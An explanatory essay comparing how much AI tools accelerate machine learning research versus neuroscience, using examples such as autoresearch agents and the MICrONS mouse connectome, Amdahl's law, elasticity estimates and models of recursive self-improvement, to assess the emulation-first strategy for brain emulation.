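# Whether AI tools speed up machine learning research faster than they speed up neuroscience

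## The two kinds of research and the plan to emulate a brain first

Whole brain emulation attempts to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by running the same internal processes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. De novo AI is AI that engineers design and train from scratch, without copying any particular brain, as they do with today's large language models. Either could in principle produce software with general human-level ability. Researchers in both fields now use the same AI tools, which write code, search the literature and trace cells through microscope images. These tools are pre-transformative, meaning that they help researchers but cannot run a whole field of research on their own.

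AI tools may not speed up machine learning and neuroscience equally. Machine learning researchers work almost entirely on computers, while neuroscientists studying how mice see also have to raise the mice. If the tools speed up machine learning more, de novo AI will pull further ahead of emulation as they improve. The size of that difference matters to anyone who hopes to see a human brain emulated first.

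### A machine learning experiment

A small but complete example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a package in which an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) experiments overnight on a small language model. The agent reads the training code, chooses a change, such as a deeper network, and edits the one file it is allowed to change. The model then trains for five minutes on a single GPU, the kind of chip used to train neural networks, and a script scores how well it predicts text outside its training data. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred a night. The true rate is probably a little lower, because twelve five-minute runs fill the hour and leave no time for the agent to think or the program to start up.

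Runs of a more realistic size take hours. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent worked for ten weeks on a shared cluster to design an unusual kind of image-recognition network. It submitted about 150 training jobs, one at a time. The median job took 2.5 hours and the longest took six days. Together the jobs used about 2,400 GPU-hours, or 16 per job. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the average job would have cost about $32 and all of them under $5,000, not counting the cost of the agent itself.

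Industrial experiments cost more money but take hardly any longer. In *MLE Agents* (2026), an agent that improves a commercial recommendation system trained each candidate on 64 GPUs. The median run took 3.54 hours from submission to score, or about 230 GPU-hours, which would cost about $450 at the same assumed price. The agent completed 1,252 runs, which would have taken about seven months one after another, but it launched around seven candidates in parallel.

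Nearly all of the waiting in such a loop is for the chips. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) puts training at over 90 per cent of the elapsed time. So machine learning also has a bottleneck, a step the others must wait for, and an agent that thought up ideas and wrote code instantly would not remove it. The automatic score is also only a stand-in for what researchers care about. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found a design that did well on small sets of images but fell short of the best networks on ImageNet-1K, a much larger set.

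### A neuroscience experiment

The neuroscience experiment MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) comes close to what emulation would require. Several American laboratories recorded the activity of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the main account. The New York Times (2025) reports that the project began in 2016 and cost $100 million.

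The work begins with a mouse whose genes make its neurons glow when they are active. The mouse has to grow up first. The MICrONS mouse was 75 days old when its scans began. A surgeon opens a window in the skull, and the mouse then gets used to holding its head still under a microscope. In *Responses of pyramidal cell somata and apical dendrites in mouse visual cortex*, a fairly typical recording study, this habituation took two weeks. The recording itself is short. Each mouse in that study had three 70-minute sessions within three to six days. The MICrONS mouse had 14 scans in about a week, while awake on a treadmill and watching videos, and *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* estimates that the scans recorded 75,909 neurons.

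The team then killed the mouse, hardened the tissue with chemicals and cut it into more than 27,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. According to Medical Xpress' *Scientists unveil brain wiring diagram* (2021), the cutting ran around the clock for 12 days while biologists, engineers and software developers watched in shifts, ready to stop the instrument if a cut went wrong. Electron microscopes took 150 million images of the slices. A group at Princeton spent months training neural networks to align the images and trace each neuron through the stack, a step called segmentation.

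After segmentation, people have to proofread the result, finding and repairing the places where the tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two neurons into one. Schons (2026) writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that proofreading a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that pace, the recorded neurons alone would take about three million hours, and proofreading of the MICrONS tissue is still unfinished.

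The steps with known lengths account for only a few months of the nine years. The mouse took about eleven weeks to grow, and the recording and cutting together took less than three weeks. Most of the remaining time must have gone into building and adjusting the instruments, imaging, training the networks and correcting their output. AI cannot make a mouse grow faster, but it can take over much of this other work.

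Some of the delay comes from failed attempts. Schons describes a collaboration between Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google that recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain. The team needed hundreds of attempts over five years, and the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. A researcher who preserves a brain badly, or finds after slicing it that the stain missed an important molecule, needs another animal, whereas an AI agent that makes a bad edit to a training script can restore the old file. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo of one author's rough estimates, made with an AI model's help, says that chemically preparing a human brain would take at least several weeks, however much of the work robots do.

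MICrONS and the fish are at the expensive end of neuroscience, and an ordinary recording study takes far less time. But it still takes several weeks and an animal, whereas an ordinary machine learning experiment takes an afternoon and some tens of dollars.

### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) names three capabilities that emulation depends on: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model that combines the two. The model is a set of equations, one or more for each neuron, with adjustable numbers for properties such as the strength of a synapse (a connection between neurons) or the time a cell needs to recover after firing. Schons counts hundreds of these numbers in even one digital neuron with a few synapses. A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which but doesn't determine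 most of the numbers. Researchers adjust them until the model's neurons fire as the recorded ones did. To test the model, they check whether it predicts recordings they held back, and they can also put it in a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

Recording neural activity requires a living brain, and mapping the brain at the level of synapses destroys it. The best data therefore come from recording and then slicing the brain of the same animal, as in MICrONS and the zebrafish project.

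Schons describes two brain models that each lacked an ingredient. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of the fruit fly brain from the exact wiring of its 140,000 neurons. It reproduced the response to sugar reasonably well, but the group had to silence most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly or learn. The same year, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head. Schons concludes that the shortage of data for setting the models' parameters is a bigger problem than computing power.

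Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, so no amount of training on it can recover the rest.

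The 2025 report defines "whole brain" as at least 90 per cent of the neurons. It also sets a minimum standard for a model to count as an emulation, and treats the model's accuracy separately. Researchers disagree about how much detail is enough. Some would stop at neurons and synapses, and others would go down to individual molecules. Usage outside the report is looser. Schons, who led the project, writes in his essay that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's, but in an article that the Allen Institute published in May 2026 he says that in a sense they are. By the report's definition the second statement is correct, since a simulation only has to get the outputs right.

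This distinction affects the speed of research. A developer can improve a simulation with more text and more chips, but improving an emulation requires measuring what goes on inside a brain. That work depends on a wet lab, a laboratory that handles living cells, tissue, animals or chemicals. Many machine learning problems also have an agreed score, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues complain that brain emulation lacks standard criteria for judging which of two models is better.

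### The emulation-first strategy

The emulation-first strategy aims to achieve human brain emulation before de novo AI reaches general human-level ability. Salamon gives the main reasons for it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. An emulation copies a particular person, so its values are relatively well known, while designers who build a powerful AI from scratch have to get its values right in advance. Emulations could also run faster than biological people. If a country four years ahead of its rivals ran them at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years of their own time to work on safety. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents the plan as differential technology development, which means deliberately speeding up a safer technology relative to a more dangerous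 one. The plan would work only if general AI is not extremely close, if a concerted effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and if doing so created no new dangers. Even sympathetic people doubt the second condition. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a workshop that rated emulation potentially the most useful contribution of neuroscience to AI safety and also the least feasible. Schons took up the subject for safety reasons and is now less sure of them, given the pace of AI. Others object to the plan itself. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations would give AI developers new capabilities.

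Salamon was least certain about whether emulation could be made to come first. She listed computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as inputs, and noted that more of any of them would also speed up AI that borrows from the brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) treats such neuromorphic AI, which loosely follows the brain's principles, as a separate route to human-level ability. Salamon asked which technology each input speeds up more, and by how much. The same question applies to AI tools, which are now an input too.

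### Three meanings of speed-up

The answer depends on what "faster" means. One meaning is that a person finishes a task, such as writing a program or proofreading a neuron, in less time with the tool than without it. The ratio of the two times is the step speed-up, and it can be very large. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. But slicing the tissue takes as long as it did before, and speeding up a step that takes a tenth of a project's time can save at most a tenth of that time.

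Another measure is output per researcher, meaning the number of experiments, papers or lines of code that one person produces in a month. These outputs vary greatly in value. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent tried about a hundred ideas, but a single early one accounted for roughly 80 per cent of its total gain on one of the small image benchmarks, so trying two hundred would not have doubled the gain.

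The last is calendar time to a fixed goal, such as the first working emulation of a human brain. How many times shorter that time becomes is the overall speed-up, and it decides which technology comes first. Suppose that at today's pace emulation needs T_E years and human-level de novo AI needs T_A years, and that AI tools make the two projects s_E and s_A times faster overall. Emulation arrives first if T_E / s_E is smaller than T_A / s_A, which is the same as saying

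s_E / s_A > T_E / T_A.

Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, roughly twenty years away, though he says it could take twenty to fifty years longer. If emulation would take twenty years at the current pace of research and de novo AI would take ten, a figure used here only for illustration, neuroscience would have to speed up more than twice as much as machine learning for emulation to come first. If AI tools made both fields three times faster, emulation would still come second, arriving after nearly seven years compared with a little over three for de novo AI.

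Little of the available evidence measures calendar time directly. Randomised trials choose at random who may use an AI tool, then compare how long people take per task or how often they succeed. AI companies mostly publish figures on output, such as how much code their models write or how much more each engineer produces. The history of brain mapping and recording is measured in calendar years, but it mixes the effect of AI with those of better microscopes and larger budgets. Tests of brain models show how far a model is from predicting real neurons, which helps locate the goal but doesn't measure the speed of progress. Case reports, in which an agent analyses a dataset or proposes an experiment, show that something is possible but very little about how often it works. Theory can combine the speed-ups of individual steps into an overall one if someone supplies realistic numbers for the steps.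 Only expert forecasts directly address the date of a human emulation, and they rest on judgement.

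## How slow steps limit the gain from faster ones

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law turns the speed-ups of single steps into the speed-up of a whole project. It takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer does nothing for the parts of a program that have to run one after another. The same goes for a research project whose steps follow one another. If a step takes a share f of the project's time today and a tool makes it s times faster, it will take f/s from then on. Adding up all n steps gives

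overall speed-up = 1 / (f_1/s_1 + f_2/s_2 + ... + f_n/s_n).

The sum in brackets is the project's new length as a fraction of its original length. Steps that the tool cannot speed up have s = 1 and keep their full length. Even if every other step took no time, the project would still last as long as these steps do, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed one divided by their combined share of the original length.

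In a hypothetical machine learning project, ideas take 10 per cent of the time, coding 40, training runs 35 and analysis 15. If an AI tool makes coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.35 + 0.015 = 0.505 of its original time, an overall speed-up of about 1.98. Even if coding and analysis were instant, ideas and training runs would still take 0.45 of the original time, so the maximum speed-up is about 2.2.

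Another invented example is a neuroscience project that spends 35 per cent of its time preparing animals, 30 per cent recording, 20 per cent on analysis and 15 per cent on planning. If analysis becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.82 of its original time, an overall speed-up of 1.22. Even instant analysis would raise the speed-up only to 1.25, so a better analysis tool would add almost nothing.

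If emulation and de novo AI were both ten years away at today's pace, and these two projects were typical of the work behind them, de novo AI would arrive after about five years and emulation after about eight. The difference comes entirely from the share of time spent on work the tool can do, which is 55 per cent in the AI project and 20 per cent in the emulation project. If the tool also made ideas and planning ten times faster, the speed-ups would rise to 2.4 and 1.5, but the ratio between them would hardly change.

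Real laboratories depart from the law in two ways. First, they overlap their steps. A laboratory that breeds mice continuously always has adults ready, so the eleven weeks a mouse takes to grow delay the first experiment but not later ones. Second, they change what they do when a step becomes faster. A neuroscientist with tenfold faster analysis might simulate each experiment beforehand and drop the ones that look uninformative. If that also halved the animals and recordings in the invented neuroscience project, the speed-up would rise from 1.22 to 2.02. Halving the training runs in the machine learning project would raise its speed-up from 1.98 to 3.03. Replacing experiments with thinking therefore matters at least as much as speeding up the thinking.

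### When one input can replace another

Economists describe this kind of replacement with a constant-elasticity production function. For research it combines labour L, meaning the thinking and coding that people or AI systems do, with experiments E:

R = (γE^r + (1−γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ.

R is the pace of research, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on experiments. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily labour and experiments can replace each other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of experiments to labour by σ per cent.

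When σ is above 1, labour and experiments replace each other well, and adding labour can raise R without limit. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so the laboratory needs both. With a fixed supply of experiments, R then approaches a ceiling however much labour the laboratory adds. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, E^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns to extra labour. When σ is ½, r is −1 and the formula becomes 1 / (γ/E + (1−γ)/L), which is Amdahl's law with two inputs in place of the steps.

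The table gives the pace of research relative to today's when labour grows, experiments stay fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

With a thousand times more labour, the speed-up depends almost entirely on the elasticity, σ. With ten times more, any σ of 0.5 or above gives a speed-up of between about two and five. Pre-transformative tools, which help researchers without replacing them, are probably closer to the tenfold case. For these tools, it matters most whether σ is close to zero, because then even ten times more labour gives almost no speed-up.

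### Computing power as the bottleneck in AI research

Machine learning experiments run on chips, so the supply of computing power (compute) limits how many a lab can run. Faster coding makes this limit matter more. In the invented machine learning project, training runs took 35 per cent of the project's time before the tool arrived and 69 per cent afterwards. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expects human review and experimental capacity to become similar limits as AI research tools produce more.

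Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations of staff numbers, wages, GPU rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and they measured how strongly the labs shifted towards it. With compute itself as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. When they instead used the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model, the estimate was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

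The two results conflict because a unit of compute became cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. The largest models grew so fast that the price of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, the labs spent a shrinking share of their money on staff. This shift looks like substitution if the labs were buying much more of something that had become cheaper, but like a need that nothing else can fill if they were spending a growing share on something that had become more expensive.

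The data don't show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second regression, which probably explains much of its nearly perfect fit. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first estimate fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which is just inside the range for complements.

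*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three, though the definitions may differ. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong.

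Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill used a simpler method in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of research spending at AI labs, and use two thirds as their central figure. In a competitive market, that share equals γ if σ is 1. Ten times as much labour would then speed up research by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. The same correction cuts their estimates of the returns to AI research to a third, which matters for whether feedback loops can sustain themselves.

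Labs could get around a shortage of compute if they learned as much from small experiments as from large ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, argues that when an algorithm needs half as much compute to reach a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that ability on the same chips. A sceptic can object that only near-frontier experiments count. Forethought replies that the world can run far fewer of those than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed.

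Forethought also objects to borrowing σ from other industries. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies that even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could speed up AI software progress only about sixfold. Forethought finds this implausibly low because such researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and tune every part of the system, while a washing machine factory offers far less room for such improvements. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they describe the effect of adding workers, not of having cleverer ones. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1.

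The historical argument is a good reason to doubt that σ is near zero, though it assumes that progress has held steady, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for that quite weak. The hope that small experiments will suffice is less well supported. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson describes his University of Chicago team's finding that the improvements that help most at large scale are the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training algorithms have become 1.5 times more efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Small experiments may therefore miss part of the progress, as they did for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent. They probably suffice for much everyday tuning, but less often for the discoveries that matter most.

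### Weak links

A research project usually has many inputs, not just two, and they cannot replace one another. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) models the whole American economy this way. Producing anything takes many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines, and firms switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper. The paper sets σ between tasks at 0.3, which makes every task a weak link because plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In research, for example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

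Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that now take a share s of all spending, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ were ½, and by less at 0.3. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, would raise output by 18 per cent at σ = 0.3. They cite computers as evidence that σ is low. Chips have become vastly more powerful since 2000, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. If computers could easily replace everything else, firms would have spent a growing share on them.

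They estimate that American private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. This suggests that most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, while weak links limited the gains from improving machines on the old ones. A neuroscience laboratory might therefore gain less from the next version of its analysis software than from the first robot that can do its surgery.

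Jones and Tonetti rightly call their paper preliminary. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they describe this measurement as heroic. In their main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation had happened half as fast as in ChatGPT's answers, the figure would drop to 0.1. Forethought's objection to borrowed estimates also applies, because the value of σ comes from studies of labour and capital in the wider economy, not from research laboratories.

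The 18 per cent also leaves every worker in the same job as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a model of AI research in which people can move to the tasks that machines cannot do. If machines take over a share α of the tasks and have unlimited compute, the L people who remain limit research capacity to

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ = 0.3 and machines doing four fifths of the tasks, this ceiling is about ten times what the people could achieve alone. Jones and Tonetti's formula, which assumes that people don't switch tasks, gives a factor of two for the same numbers. The fivefold difference comes from moving everyone to the remaining fifth of the tasks.

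How much of that fivefold gain a real laboratory could get depends on what limits its work. A neuroscientist who no longer has to write analysis code can learn to operate on mice or proofread neurons, which helps if the laboratory is short of staff. But extra labor can't make mice grow faster or replace a missing GPU.

### Whether neuroscience is the more constrained field

The gap between the two fields is less obvious in the shares that researchers have estimated than in the invented ones, which made neuroscience look much more constrained. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at AI labs, while animals and recording took 65 per cent of the time in the invented neuroscience project. One figure is money and the other is time, so the match proves little beyond showing that AI research can depend on its slow input about as heavily as a mouse laboratory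 might. In the automated loop of *Deep Researcher Agent*, training took over 90 per cent of the elapsed time, so making everything else instantaneous would speed up the loop by at most another 11 per cent. Most of the gain from AI has already been made there, because an agent has replaced the people who used to write the code and read the results.

A better argument for the claim is that machine learning can relieve its bottleneck more easily than neuroscience can. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A lab can also spread one training run over more chips to finish it sooner. Neuroscientists can make more recordings by buying more microscopes and keeping more mice, but an hour of brain activity takes an hour to record on any microscope.

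Researchers in both fields can run smaller experiments. Neuroscientists can study a smaller brain, such as a fruit fly's, but applying the results to a human brain is at least as doubtful as applying results from a small machine learning model to a large one.

Better planning could help neuroscience more than machine learning. If AI tools had halved the hundreds of attempts that the zebrafish project needed, they would have saved time on steps that analysis programs cannot speed up. Failed attempts in machine learning take far less time, so avoiding them would save less.

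Connectomics is another exception, because people do much of the slow work in making a wiring map and proofreading is already getting faster. The claim that neuroscience is more constrained is therefore most believable for experiments on living animals, where researchers have to wait for biological processes, and is a reasonable guess for the rest of the field. The estimates of σ above cover AI labs and the general economy, but not neuroscience laboratories.

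Researchers could replace the guess with measurements from finished projects in both fields. They would need to count the calendar days on which each step alone held up the rest, and how many of those days went on repeating failed experiments. Hours of work are not enough, because people analyse one dataset while they wait for the next. Applying Amdahl's law to each step's share of the days would give each field's maximum speedup for any list of steps that AI tools can speed up. In the invented example, neuroscience would gain as much as machine learning if the tools could speed up steps that take 55 per cent of its time instead of 20 per cent.

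Estimating σ requires several years of data on spending and prices. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI labs to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI models for research, and they found no existing data on the last of these. Neuroscience laboratories could similarly publish their spending on salaries, animals, microscope time and computing. Even with these data, if prices and spending rose together, the estimate would have the same sort of ambiguity that Whitfill and Wu ran into. Ho and Whitfill instead propose an experiment that randomly assigns compute budgets to researchers and measures how much compute affects their progress. An institute that shares its microscopes among many teams could randomly assign microscope time in the same way, though the results would take much longer.

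## Feedback from better AI to faster research

Amdahl's law gives the time an AI tool saves if the tool stays the same, but machine learning research also improves the tool. A lab that finds a more efficient way to train models gets a better model, which it can use to look for the next improvement. Gains in AI research may therefore compound. Neuroscientists use the same tools, but they mostly have to wait for someone else to improve them.

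*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems. Such loops are common in technology. For example, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. But chip makers have still needed more and more researchers to keep up their rate of progress, so a feedback loop accelerates progress only if it is strong enough.

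### The strength of a loop

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first quantity helps to produce the second. Every arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays fixed. (The elasticity of substitution is a different number.)

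The graph starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is high when a lab needs little computing power to train a model to a given ability. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700 since then, so by that measure efficiency has risen 700-fold. Higher efficiency affects the rate of further discoveries by two routes. Directly, it changes how hard the next discovery is to find. Indirectly, it gives the lab a more capable model for the same computing power, and that model helps the researchers. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of the routes add up:

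total elasticity = a + b × c.

Here a is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery, b is the effect of efficiency on the model's ability, and c is the effect of the model's ability on the rate of discovery. The numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. If the total is above 1, doubling efficiency more than doubles the rate of discovery, so the next doubling takes less time than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. At 1, every doubling takes the same time, and below 1 each takes longer than the last.

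The table shows how much the threshold matters by varying c, with a set to 0.3, b set to 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency taking a year. All the numbers are invented.

| Effect of ability on discovery (c) | Total elasticity | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 0.3 | 19 months | 203 years |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 15 months | 30 years |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
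| 1.8 | 1.2 | 10 months | 5.8 years |

In the last row, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite within eight years. That is impossible, so at least one of the elasticities would have to fall first. When c is 0.8, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, but it still cuts the time needed for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, from 203 years to 30. Real labs also hire people and buy chips, so their progress need not slow down as it does in the upper rows.

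Burtsev independently arrived at a similar threshold. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics and defines it as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. Adding staff or compute speeds up progress without changing this number in his basic model, so fast progress alone doesn't show that a lab has crossed the threshold. The length of a cycle also limits the feedback, because an improvement's effect can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research a lab does. With a reproduction number of 2 and a new model every six months, the effect can grow at most fourfold a year.

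### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that the loop sustains itself if the product of three factors exceeds 1: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, how much research effort rises with the model's ability, and how much ability rises with efficiency. They set the first factor at 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that ability rises by about 0.065 points for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The loop then sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

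They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. This assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that it now makes them four times as productive, as engineers at the company reported in a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. The loop's strength would then be a little under 0.6, below the 1 it needs. The survey appeared in Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the score gain don't quite correspond.

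Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With that estimate, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already sustain itself. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it applies to people's work, which is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill guess, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3 per cent per point, which is below even the lower threshold. The loop therefore probably does not yet sustain itself, but its distance from the threshold is very uncertain.

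Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to strengthen. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and companies' own measurements are consistent with this trend. If research speed responds more strongly to each new model, the loop could cross the threshold even if nothing else changed.

### Diminishing returns to AI research

The main obstacle to the feedback loop is that research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

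Economists measure this feedback by how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it up, progress would accelerate when this number was above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the 1.89 estimate, counted only staff as research effort. Their correction for compute would reduce it to about 0.6, so it gives little support to the view that AI research is already past the threshold.

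The paper's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It concerns efficiency in running models, meaning how much research work a chip can do on tasks that AI already handles. The paper treats this separately from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can handle, and finds that sustained acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips across more and more tasks, leaving less AI labour for each.

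Across 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49 per cent, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. The 49 per cent depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a probability. It is probably also too high, because the model leaves out the chips that labs need for experiments and training, and its estimate of capability assumes that whether AI can do a task depends only on how long the task takes a person.

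METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a more direct test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work on the same problem costs roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and its returns diminish much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, but it suggests that a lab can't overcome diminishing returns simply by buying more agents.

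Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about the effect of adding researchers. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, whereas a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within weeks by installing more hardware, or within hours by taking chips from other work. They therefore think diminishing returns may slow research only slightly, unless AI progress stops before AI systems become useful researchers. But they apply this argument only to the thinking part of research, and the NanoGPT result gives a reason to doubt it even there. Many copies of one model may look for the same improvements and run out of them together.

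The loop can also stall if AI improves only part of what makes a model efficient. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI eliminates the compute needed for one. Efficiency doubles, but the other process then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, as in making a model run faster, and less in the design of new architectures. Burtsev finds that acceleration can also end by itself when research gets harder faster than the feedback strengthens.

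### Chips and other physical steps

AI progress depends partly on making physical things. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, about elevenfold a year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain. AI can help to design better chips, but companies still have to make them, and Genewein and colleagues conclude that such physical steps will dampen the feedback from better AI to faster research.

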